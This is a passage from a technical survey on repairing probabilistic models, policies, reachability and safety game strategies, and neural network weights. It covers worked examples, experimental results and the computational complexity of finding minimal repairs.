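Deriving the formula soon becomes the slowest step as the model grows. Bartocci and colleagues repaired a model of an attack on the internet's name servers, in which an intruder plants a false address by guessing an identification number. The defence varies the port number as well, so the intruder must guess both, and the repair finds the smallest range of ports that keeps the chance of a successful attack to 5%. Deriving the formula took 0.4 seconds with 10 states and almost nine hours with 14,992, even though there was only one number to adjust. The optimisation itself did not slow down as the number of states grew.

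Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues (2015), in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, avoid the formula. Their algorithm uses a model checker to calculate the probability of an eventual violation from each state. It then picks a state on a likely path to the violation, moves some probability from its more dangerous successors to its safer ones, and repeats the process. They prove that each step lowers the probability of a violation from at least one state and raises it from none, and that the procedure can't get stuck before reaching the lowest achievable risk, provided its steps don't shrink towards zero. The algorithm is therefore sound and complete under that condition, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest repair, because it doesn't consider the size of the change when choosing which state to modify.

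One test of stepwise repair used a robot that crosses a square grid, following a policy learned by reinforcement learning. The limit on the probability of entering a fatal state was 0.001. On a 48×48 grid, 77 repair steps reduced the probability from 0.159 to 0.001 in under two seconds. On a 512×512 grid, with 262,145 states, calling the model checker after every step took too long. Repairing 20 states between checks met the limit in under three minutes, but the probability fell to zero, which suggests that the policy changed more than the specification required. On a grid with over a million states, even 100 repairs between checks reduced the probability only from 0.105 to 0.036, still 36 times the limit.

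Another way to save time is to repair a simplified model. Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros (2018), in *Abstract Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems*, merge the states into a few groups and record the lowest and highest probability of moving from one group to another. They repair this grouped model and translate the changes back to the individual states. If they find no repair, they split the groups and try again. The method is sound because the full model satisfies the specification whenever the grouped model definitely does. However, each change applies to many states at once, including some that didn't need it. The table compares this method with the same algorithm applied directly to the full model. The size of a repair is the sum of the absolute changes in transition probabilities.

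| Model | States | Time, direct | Change, direct | Time, grouped | Change, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice game | 3,843 | 8 h 30 min | 230.6 | 0.1 s | 322.9 |
| Network address protocol | 3,203 | 2 h 36 min | 57.6 | 0.2 s | 2,624.8 |
| Message authentication | 4,804 | 12 h 20 min | 268.8 | 0.2 s | 268.8 |
| Gambler with limited funds | 3,521 | 8 h 3 min | 30.7 | 45 min | 103.4 |

Grouping doesn't increase the size of the change for message authentication, but makes it about 45 times as large for the address protocol. Finer groups reduce the change. In a version of the address protocol with 6,403 states, going from 5 groups to 3,204 cut the change from 5,248 to 512, but increased the time from 0.2 seconds to more than an hour and a half.

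### Changing the policy or changing the world

Model repair can produce changes that nobody can make. Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros improve a player's chances in the dice game by biasing the dice. In a small version of the address protocol, their repair lowers the probability that a query goes unanswered from 0.99 to 0.58, a change that would probably require a better network. The name-server example is more realistic because the repair can adjust only the range of ports, which the defender controls.

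The owner of a policy controls only the probabilities of its actions. If the repair adds $v_{s,a}$ to the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, with the additions in each state summing to zero, then the transition probabilities change by

$$Z(s, s') = \sum_a v_{s,a}\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The rows of this $Z$ always sum to zero, so policy repair is a special case of model repair that allows only adjustments of this form. At junction A, a general model repair could make the vehicle reach B1 less often without changing how often it reaches B2. The vehicle has no action that does this, because the detour avoids both junctions equally. On the Frozen Lake ice, away from the edges, no policy can make the agent move in any given direction more than a third of the time, so a repair that raised this to one half would require less slippery ice.

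The same difficulty arises with Pathak and colleagues' robot, which learned its strategy by reinforcement learning. Their algorithm changed the transition probabilities of the Markov chain that the strategy and the environment form together, so the repair is usable only if some mixture of the robot's available actions produces the new probabilities.

### Counterfactual strategies

*Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kobialka, Gerlach et al., 2025) keeps the environment fixed and searches only over strategies. Given a strategy that leads to a bad outcome with probability above a limit $\gamma$, it looks for the closest strategy that keeps that probability at or below $\gamma$. This is policy repair mathematically, although the paper presents the result as an explanation, such as advice to a bank's client on how to avoid being refused a loan.

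The distance between the original and repaired strategies combines three quantities based on $W(s)$, the amount of probability that moves between actions in state $s$: the number of states where the strategy changes, the average change over all states, and the largest change in any state. The owner chooses the weights, which are equal in the experiments.

To avoid deriving one enormous formula, they treat the probability of the bad outcome from each state as an unknown in its own right. Let $x_{s,a}$ be the new probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $p_s$ the probability of eventually reaching the bad outcome from $s$. The main constraints are

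$$p_s = \sum_a \sum_{s'} x_{s,a}\, P(s' \mid s, a)\, p_{s'}, \qquad p_{s_0} \le \gamma,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, and $p_s$ is 1 at the bad outcome and 0 wherever the bad outcome is out of reach. Further constraints make each state's action probabilities sum to 1 and calculate the distance, using a yes-or-no variable for each state to count the changes. Kobialka and colleagues prove that this program has a solution exactly when an acceptable strategy exists, and that the solution is the closest one. Unlike the model repair of Bartocci and colleagues, it can set an action's probability to 0 or start using an action that the old strategy never took.

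The problem is hard to solve because the products $x_{s,a}\, p_{s'}$ multiply one unknown by another. This makes the problem nonconvex, so the solver can't rely on moving downhill to find the best answer. Another consequence, as the junction example showed, is that averaging two acceptable policies can give an unacceptable one.

Their loan example is small enough to check by hand. An impatient client fills in the application without advice and makes a mistake 5% of the time, which under this strategy always ends in rejection. The bank grants half of the remaining applications and returns the other half for rework. The client then gives up with probability 0.7 and resubmits with probability 0.3, and a resubmitted application fails one time in five. The probability of rejection is

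$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2) = 0.411.$$

The limit on the probability of rejection is 0.2. The closest acceptable strategy changes one decision. When the bank returns the application, the client gives up with probability 0.14 instead of 0.7. This brings the probability of rejection to 0.198 without changing the bank's behaviour. The change of 0.56 is close to the smallest possible even if strategies are compared only by their largest change in any state, since every acceptable strategy requires a change of at least 0.51 in some state.

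Kobialka and colleagues then tested the method on four sets of real records: customers' use of a service that assesses programming skill, two collections of bank loan applications, and 10,000 listening sessions from Spotify. They learned a decision process from each set, generated ten random strategies for each model, and tried eleven limits, from 0.0001 to 1, for each strategy. In every case from the first three datasets, the solver either found the closest strategy or showed that none existed, and it never took longer than about five seconds. In one loan model, the repair reduced the probability of a negative outcome from 0.64 to 0.09, partly by making the client more likely to continue after the first offer.

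The Spotify models were much larger. Kobialka and colleagues built them from increasing shares of the data and report that the method copes with up to 10,000 states and 20,000 transitions, which is generous given its results on the harder cases. With limits of 0.4 or looser, the solver finished within seconds on every model, but they class these cases as trivial. The hard cases had limits of 0.2 and 0.3, with 200 attempts for each share of the data. Using 10% of the data, the solver found the closest strategy in 10 attempts, proved that no acceptable strategy existed in 188, and ran out of time in 2. With half the data or more, it ran out of time in all 200. The method therefore finds true minimal repairs for small models, but for the largest ones it succeeds mainly when there is little to repair or no repair exists.

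The paper suggests two ways to make the results more useful. An owner who accepts any repaired policy within a fixed distance of the original can skip the minimisation, which reduces the computation needed. The program can also search for several repairs in turn, with a reward for differing from those already found. On the three smaller datasets, the later repairs were about as close to the original as the first but used different actions, so an owner would have a real choice.

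These methods all treat a policy as a table with a separate entry for every state. A neural network would still have to be adjusted to reproduce the repaired table, and changing its weights to correct the action in one state usually affects other states.

### Changing the reward or the training data

An owner can also intervene earlier, by changing the reward or the data the policy learned from and then training again. The smallest change to a reward need not produce a small change in the policy, because the distance between two rewards is a poor guide to how much behaviour will change. Suppose that braking at a B junction loses two minutes and the reward treats a crash as equivalent to losing $c$ minutes. Carrying on is then equivalent to losing $c/2$ minutes on average, so the best policy brakes only if $c$ is above 4. Raising $c$ from 1 to 3.9 has no effect at these junctions, while raising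 it from 3.9 to 4.1 changes the action at both.

Removing or relabelling dangerous manoeuvres in the training data can make a policy safer if it learns by imitating recorded drivers. But removing records is dangerous when the data are used to estimate how the environment behaves. Deleting enough crashes from the logs would bring the junction model below its 1% limit, but the vehicle would crash as often as before. Changing such data makes sense only when the records are wrong.

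### When the model is uncertain

The guarantees in this section apply to the model, and most models are estimates. Kobialka and colleagues, for example, learned theirs from finite records. Engineers can add a safety margin by replacing each estimated probability with an interval and requiring the specification to hold for every value in it. Suppose the vehicle's owners know only that it reaches each B junction with a probability between 0.03 and 0.05. Guaranteeing the 1% limit even at 0.05 raises the smallest sum of squared changes from 0.54 to 0.62, and the probability of the detour from 0.72 to 0.78. More data would narrow the interval and allow a smaller repair.

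Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, apply this idea to a related problem. They take one recorded run that went badly and look for the fewest changes of action that would have led to a good enough result. This is difficult partly because the transition probabilities are uncertain, but also because even known probabilities don't determine what would have happened under a different action. For example, if the vehicle crashed at B1, the probabilities don't determine whether it would still have crashed at that moment had it braked less sharply. They describe each action separately and leave open whether the same chance events affect both. Many causal models fit the same probabilities and give different answers.

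Lally and colleagues handle both kinds of uncertainty with intervals. They estimate a range for each transition probability from simulated runs, and from these they derive ranges for what would have happened under other actions, given what did happen. If the first set of ranges contains the true model with 90% confidence, so does the second. They then plan for the worst case within the ranges while keeping count of the changes. If $k$ changes remain at time $t$, the best guaranteed total reward from state $s$ is

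$$V(s,t,k) = \max_a \min_{\tilde P} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a) + V(s', t+1, k - \mathbb{1}[a \ne a_t])\big],$$

where $a_t$ is the recorded action, $\tilde P$ is any set of probabilities within the ranges, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ subtracts one change whenever the new action differs. Once $k$ reaches zero, the plan must follow the recorded actions. The answer is the smallest $k$ whose guaranteed reward from the start is high enough.

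One run through a simulated grid ended in a fire. Changing a single action avoided the fire in most cases, but the agent never reached its goal. Changing two actions took it to the goal more than 60% of the time. The number of changes needed therefore depends on what counts as a good enough result.

The experiments also show the risk of relying on a single causal model. On Frozen Lake, with ranges estimated from 100,000 simulated runs, the robust plans had an average worst-case reward of 34.6, almost the same as the 34.7 achievable with exact knowledge of the probabilities. Plans based on one popular causal model averaged −4.8. In several environments, that model also suggested fewer changes than were needed. The robust method was also faster, taking 10 seconds instead of 293 to construct the ranges for an aircraft navigation task.

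The method is robust only across causal models that satisfy two assumptions about how luck carries over between actions, and without these assumptions the ranges are often too wide to be useful. The method also assumes that the owner knows which transitions are possible, even if their probabilities are uncertain. Its output is a plan for replaying one particular run, with actions that depend on the time step. An owner can use the plan to see which decisions caused a failure, but correcting the policy for future runs is a separate task.

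## The computational difficulty of finding the smallest repair

The solver that Kobialka and colleagues used ran out of time on every hard case once the Spotify model included at least half the data. A better solver might get further, but for several versions of the repair problem, no algorithm is fast on every case, provided a widely believed conjecture holds. In a game, it can be easy to find a winning strategy but hard to find the one closest to the original. For a neural network, even checking a finished repair is hard.

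### Strategy repair and vertex cover

A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every case of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its cube. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, which would mean that P and NP differ, but nobody has published a proof. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described the question as unsolved in late November 2026. At that time, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported only rumours.

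Strategy repair means changing as few of a player's moves as possible to get a winning strategy, one that reaches the target against any opponent from every position where some strategy can. Gaillard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a winning strategy exists within $k$ changes of the old one is NP-complete. An algorithm can quickly check a proposed strategy by working backwards from the target to find where the strategy wins, comparing this with where the player could win at all, and counting the changed moves. A similar backward search quickly finds a winning strategy if its distance from the old one doesn't matter.

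The proof that finding the smallest repair is hard translates another NP-complete problem, vertex cover, into strategy repair. Vertex cover asks whether $k$ vertices of a graph are enough to touch every edge. In the graph $a$–$b$–$c$, choosing $b$ alone touches both edges, but choosing only $a$ misses the edge between $b$ and $c$.

The matching game has a target and two positions for each vertex, one where the player moves and one where the opponent does. At a vertex, the player can go to the target or hand the move to the opponent, who must then go to the player's position at a neighbouring vertex. Under the old strategy, the player always hands over the move and never wins, because the opponent can move back and forth between $a$ and $b$ forever.

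Suppose the repair makes the player go from $b$ to the target. From $a$, the player still hands the move to the opponent, who can go only to $b$, and the player wins from there. The same happens from $c$, so this one change repairs the whole strategy. Changing only $a$ fails because the opponent can keep moving between $b$ and $c$.

The same argument works for any graph. If the changed vertices touch every edge, then all neighbours of an unchanged vertex are changed, so the opponent gets at most one move after the player hands over. If they miss an edge, the opponent can move back and forth along it forever. The smallest repair therefore has as many changes as the smallest vertex cover, and a fast algorithm for one problem would solve the other. Finding a winning strategy is easy in all these games, since the player can go to the target from every vertex, so the difficulty comes only from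 requiring the fewest changes.

### Exact and greedy algorithms

Gaillard and colleagues give an exact algorithm that searches possible repairs. It finds the positions where the current strategy already wins and picks a position outside them from which the player could enter in one move. It then tries making that move, which counts as one change, and also tries keeping the old move there permanently, if the player can still win that way. It solves the remaining problem in each case and returns the repair with fewer changes. Since each choice can double the work, the running time can grow exponentially.

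A test called MustFix avoids some of the doubling. It checks whether any winning strategy keeps the old move at the chosen position. If none does, the algorithm must change the move and doesn't need to explore keeping it. In random games with 100 positions, the test cut the average time from 150 seconds to 7.6.

Their greedy algorithm never considers keeping the old move. At each step it makes the change that turns the most positions into winning ones. It always returns a winning strategy and runs in polynomial time, but it can make unnecessary changes. They show this with a game of five positions, all of them the player's:

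| Position | Old move | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | to 1 | none needed |
| 1 | to 3 | to the target |
| 2 | to 4 | to the target |
| 3 | stays at 3 | to 2 |
| 4 | to 3 | to 1 |

Every repair has to change position 3, because its old move goes nowhere. Two changes are enough, sending 3 to 2 and 2 to the target, because every other position leads to 3. The greedy algorithm makes three changes. It starts with position 1, because that also lets position 0 reach the target, then changes 4, which lets 2 reach the target, and then changes 3.

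On random games the greedy algorithm was almost always optimal. It did worse on games built from vertex cover problems, where MustFix never applies. With 20 vertices, it made about eight changes for every seven needed (the average ratio of exact to greedy changes was 0.875). With 80 vertices the exact algorithm took 23 minutes and the greedy one 11 seconds, and with 100 vertices the exact algorithm exceeded its 30-minute limit. Gaillard and colleagues have no proof that the greedy result is always within some factor of the best.

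### Merging equivalent positions

Calamoneri, Gaillard and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games via a Graph Quotientation*, shrink the game before searching for a repair. Changing the strategy at one position often rescues other positions too, because the old strategy already leads from them to the changed one. The method finds the positions where a change rescues a maximal set, meaning that no other single change rescues the whole set and more. It then merges each of these sets into a single position.

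Merging still allows a smallest repair to be found, because some smallest repair leaves each set unchanged except at its key position. If a repair changes moves elsewhere in the set, the owner can undo them and change the move at the key position instead, which rescues the whole set without making the repair larger. Calamoneri and colleagues prove that a smallest repair of the merged game translates back into a smallest repair of the original.

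In the game for the graph $a$–$b$–$c$, changing $b$ rescues every position, so all six merge into one. The only choices left in the merged position are to stay or go to the target. Staying never wins, so MustFix applies and the algorithm finds the repair without branching. If the graph also has an edge between $a$ and $c$, no single change rescues more than its own position. No positions merge at first, and the algorithm has to branch.

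The experiments follow the same pattern. In the table, accuracy is the number of changes in the exact solution divided by the number in the greedy solution. Size is the number of positions for the random games and the number of graph vertices for the others. The time limit was 15 minutes.

| Type of game | Size | Exact, original | Exact, merged | Greedy accuracy, original | Greedy accuracy, merged |
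|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, few moves per position | 3,000 | 317 s | 57 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vertex cover, few edges | 1,000 | mostly timed out | 11 s | 0.85 | 0.999 |
| Vertex cover, many edges | 70 | not reported | 155 s | 0.74 | 0.86 |

For graphs with many edges, the exact algorithm took 2 seconds on the merged game at 50 vertices, 28 seconds at 60 and 155 seconds at 70. It could not finish larger cases within the limit. Merging makes strategy repair much easier in many games, but the problem remains NP-complete.

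### When the smallest safe repair is easy

Avoiding an unsafe state can be much easier than reaching a target. Suppose the repaired policy must choose one action per state and stay safe from every state where safety is possible. Let $W$ be the set of those states, the complement of the losing set. An algorithm can compute $W$ by starting with all states that are not themselves unsafe and repeatedly deleting each state where every action might lead outside the remaining set, until nothing changes. Every round but the last deletes at least one state, so the computation is fast. *Program Repair as a Game* (Jobstmann, Griesmayer and Bloem, 2005) uses the same construction to repair faulty programs.

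The smallest repair changes exactly the states in $W$ whose current action might leave $W$. The proof is short:

- If the action in some state of $W$ might lead into the losing set, no later choice can rule out a violation. The policy is not safe from that state, so every repair must change it.
- Every state in $W$ has at least one action that is certain to stay in $W$, so a replacement is always available.
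- Once every action in $W$ stays in $W$, a run that starts there never leaves, and $W$ contains no unsafe state. No other changes are necessary.

The owner can make each correction separately, because a correction in one state doesn't change whether another state needs one. In a reachability game, a strategy can stay among the winnable positions forever without reaching the target. The old strategy does this in the $a$–$b$–$c$ game, where every position is winnable.

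If only the starting state must be safe, the choices interact again. Suppose the junction vehicle must never crash. If the policy must be safe from every state, it needs two changes, one at B1 and one at B2. A needs no change because its current action leads only to the goal or to a junction where the vehicle can still brake. If the vehicle only has to be safe when it starts at A, one change is enough: taking the detour at A. The faults at B1 and B2 remain but are unreachable from A.

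A repair for one starting state can steer around faulty states instead of correcting them, and finding the route that needs the fewest changes is hard in general. Suppose every decision state in a safety game is given an extra action that causes an immediate violation, and the old policy always chooses that action. A repair must then change the action at every decision state the repaired policy can reach, and nowhere else, so the smallest repair is the safe strategy that reaches the fewest decision states. *Small witnesses, accepting lassos and winning strategies in omega-automata and games* (2011) proves that even approximating this minimum number to within any constant factor is NP-hard. *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (2012) concludes that the practical options are heuristics and exhaustive search, for example with integer linear programming.

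An owner who can accept the extra changes has good reason to prefer the easy version. It is fast and exact, and it also protects the system if a disturbance pushes it into a state the policy would not normally visit.

The difficulty also depends on the objective. Jobstmann and colleagues consider objectives that require visiting certain states again and again, such as a patrol that must keep returning to two rooms. For these objectives, deciding whether any repair without extra memory exists is NP-complete, even with no limit on the repair's size. The problem that Lally and colleagues solve for a single recorded run is easier because their plan can treat each time step separately. A policy, however, has to act the same way whenever it returns to a state, so one change can affect many time steps of a run.

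### Probabilities as unknowns

When a repair adjusts probabilities, the best values may be irrational, so there may be no finite decimal to check. The natural class for such problems is $\exists\mathbb{R}$, named after the existential theory of the reals. It contains the problems that an algorithm can translate in polynomial time into the question of whether some real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. Every problem in NP is also in $\exists\mathbb{R}$, and an algorithm can solve any problem in $\exists\mathbb{R}$ with polynomial memory, though possibly in exponential time.

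*The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) classifies the difficulty of the question behind model repair. It considers Markov chains in which each transition probability is a fixed number or has the form $x$ or $1-x$ for some parameter $x$, which may appear in several places. The question is whether some parameter values bring the probability of reaching a given state to at most, or at least, a given threshold. Even for chains without loops, this problem is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in $\exists\mathbb{R}$.

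The proof turns polynomials into chains. Following a path multiplies probabilities and combining alternative paths adds them, so a chain that takes two steps of probability $x$ computes $x^2$. Negative terms need some rearrangement. Junges and colleagues use the example

$$-2x^2y + y = 2(1-x)xy + 2(1-x)y + 2(1-y) + y - 2.$$

Every term on the right except the final $-2$ is a positive number times a product of probabilities. Adding 2 and dividing by 8 leaves only these terms, with coefficients that add up to less than 1, so a chain can reach its target with probability $(-2x^2y + y + 2)/8$. This probability is at most 1/4 exactly when the original polynomial is at most zero. An algorithm that could always determine whether a chain can meet its limit could therefore also determine whether a polynomial can reach zero or below for parameters between 0 and 1.

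The difficulty depends on the type of limit and the number of parameters. The last row of the table covers models with open choices, like the virus model, where the limit must hold for the worst strategy.

| Model and limit | Any number of parameters | Fixed number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain, "at most" or "at least" | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete | in P |
| Markov chain, "less than" or "more than" | NP-hard, in $\exists\mathbb{R}$ | in P |
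| Markov decision process, worst strategy, any of these | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete | in NP |

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A strict limit may be easier to handle because, if any solution exists, nearby rational solutions exist too, whereas with a non-strict limit the only solution may be irrational. Excluding zero probabilities, as Bartocci and colleagues do, doesn't change the results for "at most" and "at least" limits.

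These results are about whether an acceptable setting exists, but they extend to the smallest repair. Junges and colleagues show that the problem stays in $\exists\mathbb{R}$ when any further polynomial constraint on the parameters is added. A limit on distance, such as $\sum_k w_k v_k^2 \le D$, is such a constraint. A large enough $D$ excludes nothing, so deciding whether a repair exists within distance $D$ is at least as hard as deciding whether any repair exists. The problem is therefore $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete when the limit is "at most $D$".

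The problem is easier when there are few parameters. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) explains that the time needed to decide such a system is polynomial in the length of its coefficients but exponential in the number of unknowns and the degree of the polynomials. Bartocci and colleagues derive a formula for the risk, which helps because it removes the separate unknown for each state and leaves only the parameters.

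The hardness proof relies on using one parameter in several states. A policy with access to the full state can set its action probabilities separately in each state, and finding the safest such policy is in P. Most real robots have only sensor readings, so their policies must use the same probabilities in all states that produce the same readings. Junges and colleagues note that choosing such a policy, with a fixed amount of memory, is equivalent to their parameter problem.

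These results don't establish how hard it is to find the closest acceptable policy under full observation, which is the problem Kobialka and colleagues solve. A related problem suggests that full observation doesn't always make the computation easier. Choosing a memoryless strategy that makes the distance between two starting states small enough is also $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete, according to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of complete problems.

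### Verifying and repairing networks

For a neural network, even checking whether a repair is needed is computationally difficult. According to Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, checking that a fixed ReLU network gives acceptable outputs for every input in a region is co-NP-complete. For problems in co-NP, every "no" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check quickly, and here that proof is a counterexample. Once the pattern of active units is fixed, the network becomes affine, and a linear program can find a faulty input with that pattern if one exists. However, the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of units.

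The hardness proof encodes a logical formula in a network. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which is true if at least one of three variables has a stated value. Deciding whether some assignment makes every clause true is a standard NP-complete problem. Wurm gives the network one input per variable and treats values above one half as true. A few ReLU units per variable and per clause make the output equal the number of true clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 give no higher output than the nearest true-or-false assignment. With $m$ clauses, the output therefore stays below $m$ for every input exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

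Verification can be hard even when a network has few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes an assignment to all of a formula's variables in a single input between 0 and 1. Its narrow network outputs zero for some input if the formula has a solution, and otherwise always outputs at least one half.

Repair adds a choice of weights. Let $N_\theta$ be the network with weights $\theta$, $X$ the set of inputs and $Y$ the set of acceptable outputs. Wurm asks whether changing at most $k$ of the original weights can achieve

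$$\exists \theta \;\; \forall x \in X : \; N_\theta(x) \in Y.$$

If the new weights must come from a finite grid, such as the values a chip can store, repair is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, an easily checked condition holds?" Repair has this form because one can guess the new weights and then solve an ordinary verification problem. If the weights can be any real numbers, Wurm places repair in the class of exists-forall sentences over the reals. These have the same form, but the choices and responses are real numbers and the condition consists of polynomial equations and inequalities.

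Both classifications are upper bounds. Wurm conjectures, but does not prove, that repair is complete for each class, so it might turn out to be easier. It can't be easier than verification, because with $k = 0$ the question is whether the existing network satisfies the specification. A proof that P equals NP would put the grid version in P, along with the rest of the polynomial hierarchy, but would not by itself do the same for the continuous version.

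### Why unknown weights are harder than unknown inputs

Repair falls in a harder class than verification because it involves multiplying unknowns by each other. A unit multiplies each incoming value by a weight and adds the results. During verification the weights are known, so the sum is linear in the unknown values. During repair the weights being changed are also unknown, and so is any incoming value that depends on the input or on another changed weight. The product of two unknowns is not linear. A path through several changed layers multiplies several unknown weights, so the degree of the resulting polynomial grows with the number of changed layers.

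Wurm isolates this effect by studying networks without ReLUs. With fixed weights, such a network is affine, and a linear program can verify it. Wurm then lets each weight vary within an interval, as it might in faulty memory, and asks whether some weights and some input can produce a specified kind of output. This question is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete even when the intervals shrink as the network grows, so allowing only tiny weight changes doesn't remove the difficulty.

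The construction uses weights to represent unknown numbers. If the input is fixed at 1 and passes through weights $p$ and $q$ in turn, the output is $pq$, and requiring it to equal 1 enforces $q = 1/p$. Linear conditions on the outputs enforce sums, and sums and reciprocals are enough to express the polynomial systems in $\exists\mathbb{R}$. Since the network has only one permitted input, a property holds for some input exactly when it holds for every input. The proof therefore also shows that continuous repair is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-hard if the owner may change all the uncertain weights within their intervals. The proof requires some weights to appear in two places, as in convolutional networks, which reuse weights across an image. Wurm leaves open the case where each weight appears only once.

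A repair can exist when weights are continuous but not when they are restricted to a grid. Suppose two successive layers share a positive weight $w$, the input is 1, and the output must be exactly 2. The only solution is $w = \sqrt{2}$. If $w$ must be a multiple of 0.01, there is no solution, since $1.41^2 = 1.9881$ and $1.42^2 = 2.0164$. Wurm observes that repair tools typically search over continuous weights and round afterwards, so a repair that works before rounding may fail after it. Owners should therefore run the verifier on the rounded network.

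### What hardness means for an owner

Worst-case hardness rules out an algorithm that is fast and exact on every case, unless P equals NP, but it doesn't determine how long a particular repair will take. With merging, the exact algorithm repaired random games with 4,000 positions in about 140 seconds, although each repair needed more than 900 changes. It failed on some vertex cover games with fewer than 100 vertices. Neither kind of game came from an engineer's system, so owners have to test which kind their own problem resembles. They also can't rely on noise to make a hard network easy to verify. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, no exact verifier for ReLU networks runs in expected polynomial time, even after random changes to every weight.

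In strategy repair, owners can use a greedy method that gives up only minimality. The repaired strategies still win from every position where winning is possible, but in the worst group of tests they needed about a third more changes than necessary. That is often acceptable, especially when the distance is only a rough guide to how much behaviour will change. The extra changes matter more when each one is a burden in itself, as with the rescue robot's radio messages.

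Repairing a network still requires solving the verification problem even when the change need not be the smallest, so practical methods also restrict what they repair. Changing a single layer avoids products of unknown weights and can reduce the search to a linear program. Restricting the specification to single decisions avoids the closed loop, where exact reachability is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case. When several layers may change, Wurm's result on uncertain weights suggests that the integer programs used by many verifiers will not be enough, because encoding the uncertain-weight problem compactly as an integer program would imply that $\exists\mathbb{R}$ equals NP. The alternative is polynomial optimisation, which is usually slower.

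Fast heuristics are weakest when no repair exists, because failing to find a repair does not prove that none exists. Owners need that proof before they relax a safety requirement on the grounds that no policy in the allowed class can meet it.

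## Provable edits to the weights of a neural network

The easiest weights to repair are those in a network's last layer, because the output is a weighted sum of hidden values that the edit leaves alone. A network with one input and two hidden units shows the calculation:

$$N(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Suppose the network turns a sensor reading $x$ into a speed command, and the specification allows a command of at most 3.5 at $x = 3$. The hidden units output 3 and 2 there, so the command is $2 \times 3 - 2 = 4$. If a repair adds $a$ to the first output weight and $b$ to the second, the specification becomes

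$$3(2 + a) + 2(-1 + b) \le 3.5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 3a + 2b \le -0.5.$$

This is a single linear constraint, and the smallest edit is different under each norm. The last row of the table shows an edit that is not the smallest under any of them.

| Edit | $a$ | $b$ | Output at 3 | Output at 1 | Output at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Smallest in L2 | −0.115 | −0.077 | 3.5 | 1.885 | 9.15 |
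| Smallest in L1 | −1/6 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.833 | 9.33 |
| Smallest in L∞ | −0.1 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| Second weight only | 0 | −0.25 | 3.5 | 2 | 8.75 |

All three minimal edits change the output at $x = 1$, which did not need repair, because the first weight affects every positive input. Changing only the second weight would leave the output unchanged for every input up to 1, but this edit is larger than the minimal edit in each norm and changes the output at 10 more than any of them does. A guarantee that an edit is minimal therefore provides little information about which other inputs it affects.

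### Searching for the smallest edit with a verifier

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, use an ordinary verifier to search for repairs. A verifier normally takes a fixed network and searches for a bad input. They hold the faulty inputs constant and treat the changes to one layer's weights as the unknowns. They build a second network that takes these changes as its input and outputs what the edited network would compute on the faulty inputs. The verifier searches for changes of size at most $\delta$ that make this output acceptable, and a binary search over $\delta$ finds the smallest repair to within a small tolerance.

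Each additional faulty input needs its own copy of the network, so the queries soon become too hard to solve. Edits to the last layer are an exception because their constraints are linear, as in the worked example. A linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, can find the smallest such edit in L∞. Goldberger and colleagues used a slower verifier for L1, although a linear program can handle that norm too with extra variables.

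Their main experiment removed watermarks, secret inputs that a vendor trains a network to label unexpectedly so that the vendor can later recognise its product. Removing one is a small repair because the network has to change its answer on only one input. The network read handwritten digits with 97% accuracy and had 1,500 weights in its last layer. They removed each of 100 watermarks separately, using the smallest possible edit. The L∞ edits reduced accuracy to between 86% and 88%. The L1 edits left it at 94% on average, but at 56% in the worst case. In the case they illustrate, the L∞ edit changed almost every weight by about 0.3, while the L1 edit changed one weight by about 35.

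Accuracy fell further as the number of corrections grew. Removing five watermarks at once with L∞ edits left an average accuracy of 59%, and removing 25 left 9%, about the same as random guessing. All of these edits were provably minimal for the last layer.

Goldberger and colleagues also tried to repair one of the networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They wanted the network to satisfy a property over a whole region of inputs, so they repaired the known counterexample, ran the verifier, added any new counterexample to the list and repeated the process. They stopped the program after several days, while it was still checking the third repair.

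### Separating activations from values

Hidden layers are harder to edit because their weights determine both when a unit is active and how much it contributes. In the worked network, changing only the constant inside the second hidden unit from −1 to −0.5 lowers the output at $x = 3$ to $6 - 2.5 = 3.5$, as required, but it also makes the unit switch on at $x = 0.5$ instead of $x = 1$. As a solver varies such weights, units switch on and off at the listed inputs, so the output is no longer linear in the weights. This makes repair NP-hard even for a single layer.

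Sotoudeh and Thakur use two copies of the network, called channels. The activation channel keeps the original weights and determines which units are active. The value channel computes the output, but each of its units copies its on-or-off state from the matching unit in the activation channel. Before the repair, both channels have the same weights, so this "decoupled" network computes the same function as the original. The repair changes one layer of the value channel.

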